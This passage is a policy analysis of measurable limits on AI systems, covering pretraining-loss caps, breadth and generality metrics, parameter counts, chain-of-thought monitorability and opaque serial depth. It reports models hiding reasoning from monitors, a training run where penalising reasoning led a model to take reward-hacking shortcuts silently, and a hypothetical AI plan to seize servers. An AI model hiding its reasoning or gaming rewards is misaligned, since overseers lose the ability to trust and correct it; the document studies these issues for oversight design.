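GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A law banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

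These scores come from an index that Anthropic built, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that during those years the best score on a separate capability index began to rise almost twice as fast, at about the time reasoning models appeared. A regulator who tracked only OpenAI's loss would have missed this acceleration. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that governments were writing laws that assumed more pretraining was the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to other methods.

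Kaplan's third drawback is more serious because a cap could make matters worse. Companies that aren't allowed to improve pretraining will put more effort into the training they can still expand. "That may be a more dangerous path," he writes, as The Rupture Brief reports. Pachocki's September essay gives a reason to agree. If developers train a seemingly well-aligned model hard enough to achieve very difficult goals, it can learn to bend its reasoning to whatever achieves them.

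However, a cap on loss might keep more of a model's ability where monitors can see it. Much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning depends on working through problems in writing, which overseers can read. They cannot follow the abilities it gains from better pretraining in the same way. The cap would help only if the written reasoning still reflected the model's actual reasoning under heavier training, and Pachocki reports that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Neither he nor Kaplan has shown which effect would be larger.

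A cap would also leave companies free to look for better training methods while they waited. Zach Stein-Perlman made this point in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, adding that if another country stole those methods, the pause would probably end suddenly. He prefers limits on the compute used for AI research.

Kaplan would track a model's overall capability together with its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also offered to work with other companies on shared measures. His list covers the dangers more directly than loss does, but nothing on it has a formula as simple as the one for loss. An evaluator has to choose tasks for each item and decide how to score them.

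### Comparing scores between companies

A common limit needs a common scale, which does not yet exist. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code. Outsiders can compare how steeply the companies' loss curves fall but not the loss values, because one company's code may be easier to predict.

Even on the same text, loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 0.25. The first treats the word as one token, so its loss per token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. The second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, so its loss per token is 0.69. The models predict equally well, but the second would appear far more advanced under a limit on loss per token.

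An evaluator can easily fix this by dividing the total loss for the text by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. The total in the example is 1.39 for both models, so they would get the same score. Ivanov used a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer. When Davidmanheim raised the problem, defenders of OpenAI's proposal replied that adjusting for it would not be hard.

Agreeing on which text to use is harder. No developer should have trained on it, so it has to be either secret or newer than every model in the comparison. Ivanov used newer text. The text should be long and varied enough that a company specialising in code, for instance, gets no advantage. Later models may train on text that was once new, so evaluators would have to replace it regularly and score some older models on both versions to make the results comparable.

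Whoever runs the test also needs access to the pretrained model and the probabilities it gives to each token, but outsiders normally see only the finished product. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays on limits proposes outside checks. Kaplan mentions independent testers and evaluators who would work inside the companies.

### Loss and the five tests

Two inspectors who run the same model on the same text should get the same loss, so loss could pass the first test, measurability. It is still harder to verify than compute, which outsiders can check without access to the model, because few companies or governments would let a rival run their best unreleased model.

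Loss does well on the second test because developers know it before a model can do much harm. They can forecast it from smaller training runs and track it during pretraining, so they can stop before crossing a limit. They also know it before reinforcement learning begins and before any customer uses the model.

Whether loss passes the third test, tracking danger, depends on which models one compares. Raschka notes how well loss still matches the performance people perceive in practice, which is a reason to trust it when two models have had similar later training. When their later training differs, the model with the higher loss can perform better, as happened with GPT-4.5 and o3. Loss is also an average over all tokens, so it can't distinguish a model that has become better at designing pathogens from one that has become better at designing websites.

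Pretraining loss does worst on resistance to gaming. Developers normally want a low loss, but a limit would give them a reason to want a high one, and making a model's predictions worse is easy. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, yet it could be highly capable in every other way. A developer could get around a limit less obviously by training a model to give one particular token a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. If that token makes up one in every 1,000 tokens of the test, this adds about 100/1,000, or 0.1, to the average loss. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then score 0.78 and look less advanced than the models that began solving open mathematical problems.

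An inspector who looked at individual tokens would catch that. A developer could also leave some code out of pretraining and train the model on it later, which would be harder to distinguish from an ordinary research decision. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most other measures, but agrees that a developer could easily sabotage it on a given text on purpose. Inspectors enforcing a ban would have to expect this. Kaplan's post suggests regulatory scrutiny might deter such sabotage.

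The fifth test is whether a fixed value keeps its meaning. Ivanov estimated this using reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

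Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the result also holds for the leading closed models, which is uncertain. The slowdown could be smaller still, because the companies in the study were free to improve pretraining, and under a cap they would move that effort to later training. A fixed limit on loss should still loosen less over time than one on compute, since developers could no longer use better pretraining methods and data to gain capability within the limit. But to hold capability constant, a regulator would have to keep raising the minimum loss allowed.

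## Can breadth of capability be measured and limited?

Two models with the same pretraining loss can differ in breadth of capability, the first risk feature von Wendt lists in *Where are the red lines for AI?*. He expected broader systems to be harder to predict. A chess program can surprise people only on the chessboard, while an assistant that writes software, moves money and advises patients can surprise them in each role, so testers have to check them all.

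Breadth may also add to the danger in a way he doesn't mention, because a broad system can carry out every step of a plan without help. To take over a company's servers, an AI might have to find a software flaw, write a convincing email and pay for extra computing power. If it can't do one of these, it needs help from a person, who may refuse or raise the alarm.

Suppose a plan has ten steps, each needing a different skill. A system with a 90% chance of success at each step completes the plan about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A system that always succeeds at nine steps and always fails the tenth also averages 90%, but it never completes the plan alone. This kind of danger therefore depends on the system's weakest ability among those the plan needs.

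### How evenly a system performs

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separate how well a system performs from how evenly it does so. They arrange tasks by difficulty, h, and record the share that the system solves at each difficulty, ψ(h). Capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

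A system is general if it solves everything up to some difficulty and fails only beyond it. To measure this, they calculate M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh, which grows as the system's successes move towards harder tasks, and then the spread:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, and another solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Both have a capability of 5. The first has a spread of 0 and infinite generality, while the second has a spread of 5 and a generality of 0.2.

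This method can identify a specialist even if nobody has divided the tasks into domains. In one experiment, 48 people and 12 computer programs completed series of letters. Two programs that used arithmetic progressions solved some hard series but failed easy ones with a different pattern. Both had high capability but lower generality than most of the people.

Inspectors would first have to agree on how to measure difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, the most general program under one measure of difficulty was not the most general under another.

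Generality in this sense is also a weak indicator of danger. An assistant that can do only easy tasks, but in every field, is perfectly general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues find that general systems are more predictable, because anyone who knows how hard a task is can tell whether the system can solve it. This only partly weakens von Wendt's argument, because knowing what a system can do is different from knowing what it will do.

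### Levels and domains

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues (2023), presents a well-known grid for classifying systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly a person's range of abilities. One axis divides systems into narrow and general, and the other rates their performance. Level 1 is roughly equal to an unskilled person, level 2 matches at least the median skilled adult, levels 3 and 4 reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and level 5 outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the grid, which lists the spelling and grammar checker Grammarly as a level 3 narrow system and the Go program AlphaGo as a level 4 one. The chatbots of the time were general but only at level 1.

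The grid has only two categories, so it can't show whether one general system is broader than another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) therefore propose five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes these levels as depending on the number and diversity of tasks a system masters. A system at the fourth level can work across most domains of human thought, but an inspector would still need a list of those domains to check this.

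*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on ten domains worth ten points each, and a total of 100 means that a system matches a well-educated adult. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
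| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two models. Newer models would probably do much better, at least in reasoning. In March, *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar task without instructions. By September, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, listed GPT-6 at 99.95%.

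*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the ten-domain score with fixing its domains in advance, so nobody can narrow the list after seeing a model's results. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether a model may rely on prompting to show an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may arrive at different scores. That is tolerable in research, but under a ban two inspectors could disagree about whether a model was legal.

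The score also leaves out physical skills and gives general knowledge as much weight as reasoning. A commenter on von Wendt's post thought the most dangerous general abilities were those that let a system change the outside world in many settings, rather than broad knowledge of facts.

### The same total from different abilities

Any total can hide how a system's abilities are distributed. The scores in this table are invented.

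| System | Strategy | Persuasion | Image recognition | Long-term memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Uneven | 100 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

A limit on the average would treat the two systems alike. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the ten-domain score because averaging can let great strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar warning and recommend publishing each domain's score along with the total.

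One alternative is the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. The even system still gets 60, but the uneven one gets zero. This fits the argument that a single missing skill can stop a whole plan. But the uneven system resembles von Wendt's AI that is superhuman at strategy and persuasion but can't recognise an image, and a limit on the geometric mean would allow such a system.

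GPT-5 would also get zero, because it scored nothing for storing long-term memories. That would understate what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers work around missing abilities, for example by giving a model a whole codebase to read at once so it doesn't have to remember it, or a search tool to make up for unreliable recall. They consider such workarounds inefficient and inadequate for tasks that build on weeks of experience. Even so, a developer could keep a model under a breadth limit and supply the missing abilities through other software. Inspectors would have to test the complete system, and retest it whenever someone connected a new tool.

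### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The statistical model behind it, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, estimates one number for each AI model, its capability C, and two for each benchmark, its difficulty D and its slope a. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 20 points above that should score about 88%. A program finds the capability, difficulty and slope values that best fit all the known results. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results connect those benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored about 162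 in Epoch AI's data.

The index measures overall ability, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model, scored 96, while Yi-34B, a general model of about the same size released on the same day in November 2023, scored 117. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which can reveal strengths that the general score does not show.

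A law that set a limit on this index would have to specify a fixed version of it. Epoch AI re-estimates every score when it adds models and benchmarks, so an unchanged model could otherwise cross the limit. But the tests in a fixed version would eventually become too easy. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also objects that the distances between scores depend on statistical assumptions, as they do with IQ. This matters less for a single limit, which only requires the index to rank models correctly.

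### Do abilities rise together?

An index can summarize capability in one number because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

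Psychologists found the same pattern in people over a century ago and used the term "general factor" for what the tests have in common. Researchers look for a general factor in AI by finding the weighted combination of test scores that explains the most variation between models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) did this for 77 language models and eight benchmarks. The first combination explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second mostly reflected reasoning and the third programming.

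Other studies also found a general factor. The one Ilić and Gignac (2023) found in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* explained 65.6% of the variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models. In people, a general factor typically explains 40–60%.

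Some of this could reflect time, since newer models are better at almost everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested this with 19 models and five benchmarks. One general factor explained 90% of the variation, and still explained 77% after Krakauer removed the trend over time. Krakauer also reports that the factor weakened once reasoning models arrived, but the lowest figure, 64%, is based on four models.

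If one factor explains most of the variation, a separate measure of breadth may add little to a measure of overall ability. A language model that is better overall is usually better in most domains, so a limit on either would restrict much the same models. A regulator could then use an index of overall ability instead of defining and counting domains.

The rest of the variation may still matter for safety. Ruan and colleagues used the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that require a series of actions, and found that programming ability contributed most to success. Success at such tasks may therefore depend on a skill more specific than general ability.

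The studies also cover language models built to be good at many things, and don't include programs like AlphaGo, whose skill at Go brings no skill at law or medicine. A limit on breadth would change how developers build models. A company might train a model to excel at hacking but not at history or poetry, which would weaken the correlation that made the index useful.

### Narrow systems that could be dangerous

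A biological design tool learns from data such as protein or genetic sequences and proposes new ones with chosen properties. It may be unable to hold a conversation and would score very low on the ten-domain scale. But a tool that helps researchers design a vaccine might also help someone make a virus more harmful. Hendrycks and colleagues list "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, among the types of AI that might arrive before AGI.

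A design tool alone would not meet that definition, because someone with a laboratory would have to make the pathogen. Since a person can supply the abilities a tool lacks, breadth is a better guide to what an AI could do alone than to what a criminal could do with it.

Cyber tools may depend less on people. Hendrycks and colleagues also list "Cyberwarfare AI", which could plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids or financial systems. Much of the work in such an attack is done on computers, so a system could be skilled at nearly every step while knowing little about anything else. A limit on breadth could miss such a system even if it needed no human help.

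A limit on breadth might catch even von Wendt's persuader, which makes it a weaker counterexample. To manipulate leaders into a nuclear war, an AI would need to command language, know politics in detail and understand people well. If it had full marks in everything except vision and hearing, it would score 80 on the ten-domain scale, well above GPT-5. The general factor also suggests that a language model with superhuman skill at strategy would probably be strong in many other domains, though the factor is only a pattern among existing models.

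Von Wendt also thinks social media algorithms are harmful because they push extremist views. A commenter doubted the evidence and thought easier communication mattered more. If von Wendt is right, a narrow system can do great harm because so many people use it, and no measure of its abilities would reveal that harm.

### Where would the limit lie?

Supporters of a limit on breadth can reply that it would spare most useful narrow AI, such as spelling checkers, Go programs and tools that predict the shapes of proteins. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep The Future Human* that a ban on full AGI would leave "a lot of powerful AI". But his rule forbids only systems that combine generality with autonomy and high intelligence, so it would allow general systems that answer questions without acting on their own. A strict limit on breadth alone would ban those systems too, while leaving dangerous design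 tools legal.

Researchers working for the European Commission have proposed a way to decide whether a model is general enough for the EU's rules on general-purpose AI (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*). The AI Act itself treats a billion parameters and large-scale training as a sign of generality. The researchers would test models in four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They compare several ways of averaging the results but set no threshold, because they think the choice should depend on context and remain open to revision.

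In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) give an example of a line on overall ability. They weight a model's benchmark scores using Ruan and colleagues' method and compare the total with that of a reference model, GPT-4o. Crossing the line would trigger extra scrutiny under the AI Act, not a ban. GPT-4o is only an illustration; regulators would choose the actual reference based on law, policy and risk, and experts would update the method every six months. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4o scored 129 when it came out in May 2024, 33 points below Claude Fable 5 two years later.

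A lawmaker could also use a threshold from the AGI scales, such as the median skilled adult or 100 points. These thresholds compare a system with people but don't estimate how much harm it could do. If von Wendt is right that danger begins below human-level generality, a limit of 100 points would be too high, but his argument is no basis for choosing 50 over 90.

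## Can complexity, opacity and instability be measured and limited?

Von Wendt's *Where are the red lines for AI?* lists complexity, opacity and instability because each makes a system harder to predict. Predictability matters to inspectors because they can't test a model in every situation. They test a sample, and the results are useful only if the model behaves similarly in situations they didn't test.

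The three features don't always occur together. A phone directory holds millions of entries, yet anyone can read it. The Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid of cells, has a few published rules, but often the only way to learn where a pattern ends up is to run it. Unpredictable systems aren't always dangerous, either. A chess program's next move may surprise a grandmaster who is quite sure the program will win. A useful measure therefore has to provide information about harmful surprises, which size or strangeness alone may not do.

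### Counting parameters

Von Wendt gives the number of parameters as an example of a measure of complexity. Developers choose this number before training, and anyone who has the finished model can count the parameters. But many current models have two parameter counts that could be used.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small subnetworks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 5.5%, for each token. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore 1.7 times the size of Llama by total parameters but about an eleventh of its size by active parameters. Google's Gemini 2.5 is also a mixture-of-experts model, according to The Decoder's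 report on its model card.

A limit on either active or total parameters leaves a loophole. If the limit were on active parameters, a developer could keep adding experts, and with them stored knowledge and skill, as long as the router used only a few at a time. A limit of 400 billion total parameters would ban DeepSeek-V3 but allow a dense model with 300 billion, even though the dense model does about eight times as much computation per token.

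Neither count tracks danger well. DeepSeek Coder 33B and Yi-34B are almost the same size but score 21 points apart on Epoch AI's capability index. Parameter count also leaves out the tools, memories and other AI agents that a developer connects to a model. Yet the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the complexity that causes accidents lies more in how parts interact than in how many there are.

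### Do larger models behave less predictably?

For a time, researchers had what looked like good evidence that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. GPT-3, for example, began to do simple arithmetic only at 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, which meant that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

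Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p. If the test gives credit only for a fully correct answer, the model's expected score is p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
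|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 59% |
| 0.98 | 90% |

The skill in the first column improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's gains in arithmetic looked gradual instead of sudden.

Later work supported part of each view. Ruan and colleagues, whose study of 77 models found a general factor, also found that several abilities thought to appear suddenly follow a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could predict from weaker models. But in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even when scoring gave partial credit. In their experiments, models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally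 well. This is a problem for using parameter count as a measure, because size added little information once they knew the loss.

The scoring argument is also only partly reassuring about safety. A harmful plan that needs every step to succeed is all-or-nothing, like the arithmetic test, so steady improvement at each step can still produce a sudden rise in successful plans.

The dispute over sudden abilities was about what models can do, and it didn't settle whether larger models behave less predictably. A larger model may make fewer random mistakes, which makes it easier to predict, but it may also find more ways to reach a goal, which makes it harder to predict. Parameter count doesn't show which effect is stronger.

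### Secrecy and unreadability

People call an AI system opaque for two reasons. A company may keep information about it secret, or the network may be unreadable even to the people who built it.

Secrecy is the easier problem because a regulator can list what companies must publish and check whether they have done so. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and limits, apparently breaking promises to governments. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* checks Google's disclosures item by item. For example, it gives Google a point for naming the program that collects web pages and explaining how websites can refuse it.

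A network can be opaque even when its developer discloses everything about it. Anyone can download all 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, but the parameters don't show why the model gave a particular answer. Von Wendt meant this kind of opacity, and researchers have tried to measure it in three main ways: by how much of a network's computation they can explain, by how much its written reasoning reveals, and by how much it can compute without writing anything down.

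### How much can interpretability tools explain?

Interpretability researchers study a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, represents the activations at some point in the network as a combination of a small number of features that people can try to label. A feature might respond to legal language or to mistakes in computer code.

Researchers can measure how much such a tool misses by replacing a network's real activations with the tool's reconstruction of them and checking how much worse the network predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, expressed this loss in terms of training compute. When the best autoencoders of the time replaced activations at a single layer, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of its compute. Explaining a whole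 computation would mean replacing activations at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

Bushnaq's conversion gives a clear number, but in replies to his post Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, said that the right conversion is hard to find and that nobody knew how to judge the quality of these tools. A good reconstruction score also doesn't show that a tool explains anything, because a tool that simply copied the activations would score perfectly. An inspector would also have to judge, without a formula, whether the labels on the features were right.

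Two leading research groups have since moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems by December 2025. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The team now concentrates on work that could help safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate cases where models have misbehaved, and the worry that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as the model does more of its thinking without writing it down.

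Lindsey is hopeful about tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on these tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A law that required developers to explain a set share of a model's computation would therefore set a standard that the specialists have not met and no longer treat as their main aim.

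### How much does written reasoning reveal?

Monitorability tests measure how much a person or another AI system can learn about a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score a model's reasoning on legibility, which is whether a person can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. They wrote a prompt that lets any capable language model do the scoring, and checked that the scores changed when they deliberately damaged the reasoning. Several leading models scored highly on hard problems. The method measures how readable a model's reasoning is by default, and they say evaluators also need tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

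Other tests start from something the evaluator already knows. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes some from a set that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In one, an evaluator asks a model a hard science question with and without a hint about the answer. If the hint changes the answers, the evaluator knows it had an effect. A monitor then reads only the reasoning and the task background, and must determine whether the hint influenced the model. In another test, instructions give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, and the monitor must detect this.

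A better monitor could raise the score without any change to the model, so a law would have to specify which monitor to use and on which tasks. A related measure, controllability, is how well a model can change its reasoning when told to, for example by leaving out certain words. A model that controls its reasoning well could hide more, but controllability isn't a reliable substitute for measuring monitorability. Across 12 models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship between the two varied with the kind of control and the kind of test.

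A model can also be released before a relevant test exists. In October, Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any newer model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not exist yet.

The newest models show a worrying trend. Lindsey reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

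### The penalty that reached the reasoning

In October 2026, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by altering a test so that a broken program passes.

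The penalty made the model discuss shortcuts less, and words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. But features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number rose by the same 26%. Silent shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while open ones fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse.

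This was one small run, and Google did not use it to make any released model. But in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A limit on opacity could create the same pressure more slowly. If a model may not be released until its reasoning looks clean enough, the easiest way to comply is to train it to write clean reasoning. A test that independently establishes what the model did, as the hint test does, is harder to pass this way, but it works only as long as developers keep its results out of training. Even then, a company that trained ten versions of a model and released the one with the best score might be choosing the version that hid its shortcuts best.

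### Opaque serial depth

Another approach measures how much hidden reasoning a network's design allows. A standard language model passes each token through its layers once, in order. To carry out a longer chain of calculations than its layers allow, it has to write a token and read it back. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the length of the longest chain a system can carry out between one readable step and the next.

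To find the depth, they break the network into simple operations with at most two inputs, such as adding two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time don't add to the depth, but operations that must happen one after another do. Adding four numbers takes a depth of 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums can be added together. In general, adding n numbers takes a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

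Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. The first layer has a depth of 2 because it multiplies and then applies a simple function. The second has a depth of 4 because it also has to add four numbers. The output step has a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9. The same method gives a depth of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, one of Google's smaller open models, and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also find that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than dense ones, which is another reason not to treat parameter count as a measure of hidden reasoning.

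These numbers are upper bounds, because another arrangement of the same calculations might be shallower, and finding the shallowest is generally not practical. Upper bounds work fairly well for enforcing a limit. A bound below the limit proves that the model complies, and a developer whose bound is above it can look for a shallower arrangement.

The difficult question is what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule. The work comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A step counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people understand, such as text or code. Developers must not have added outputs without such a meaning, or changed the model so that it treats the outputs as some other kind of data. For a standard design, the depth is then about

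L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width of the network, S is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width raises it by less than 5%, even though the number of parameters roughly quadruples.

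Some newer designs allow much greater depth. A model with latent reasoning feeds its internal state back into its first layer instead of writing a token. If it does this 1,000 times, its depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass. A looped model, which repeats its layers several times before producing each token, has a depth between that of an ordinary model and one with latent reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that.

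The result can depend heavily on which steps count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes a whole passage at once and refines it over many rounds, passing internal states from one round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates a depth of 608,016 if those states are unreadable, which is 28.6 times the depth of the corresponding standard model. If they are readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the standard model. Google's researchers say they can often work out what the states mean. Sheffield and colleagues count them as unreadable and expect such interpretation to work less well as models grow.

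The measured depth also depends on the method. Google's tool gives the corresponding standard model, Gemma 4 26B, a depth of 21,235, while Sheffield and colleagues report a maximum of 17,000 for open models of this kind. The two groups allow different basic operations, and an automatic tool can give looser bounds than a calculation by hand. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated in the same way.

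Depth also misses major changes in how a model reasons. Its designers accepted this limitation so that inspectors could determine the number before training, and ordinary later training doesn't affect it. A model's depth stays the same when its reasoning turns into gibberish, and it stayed the same in Google's run as the model learned to take shortcuts silently. A developer can also train a model to do several steps of reasoning in a single pass, which leaves less for a monitor to read without making the network deeper.

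### Models that go on changing

Every test so far relies on the inspector examining the same model that people will use. If a system keeps learning after release, its behaviour may drift from what the inspector found.

An inspector can easily check whether a model has changed by recording a digital fingerprint of its parameters and comparing it with a later one. It is harder to usefully measure how much the model has changed, because a small change in the parameters can have a large effect on its behavior. Qi and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

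Small risks also add up. If a developer updates a model every week, and each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the original test would have caught, the chance of at least one such fault within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a certificate issued in January may be unreliable by December.

Memory can change a model's behaviour while its parameters stay the same. An assistant that keeps notes about its users will act differently for each of them, and after a few months none of them will have quite the system that the inspector tested. If the notes are in ordinary text, people can at least read them. One of the monitorability tests in *The First Few Tokens Matter* gives a model stored information about a user that could sway its advice, and checks whether a monitor can tell when it does.

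A developer could instead let a model store its internal activations and reload them later. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the depth of such a system as unbounded, because any amount of hidden computation could have produced the stored activations. Sheffield and colleagues would add up the depth along the longest chain of such memories. If a model with a depth of 10,000 built on its own unreadable memories through 100 sessions in a row, its total depth would be one million.

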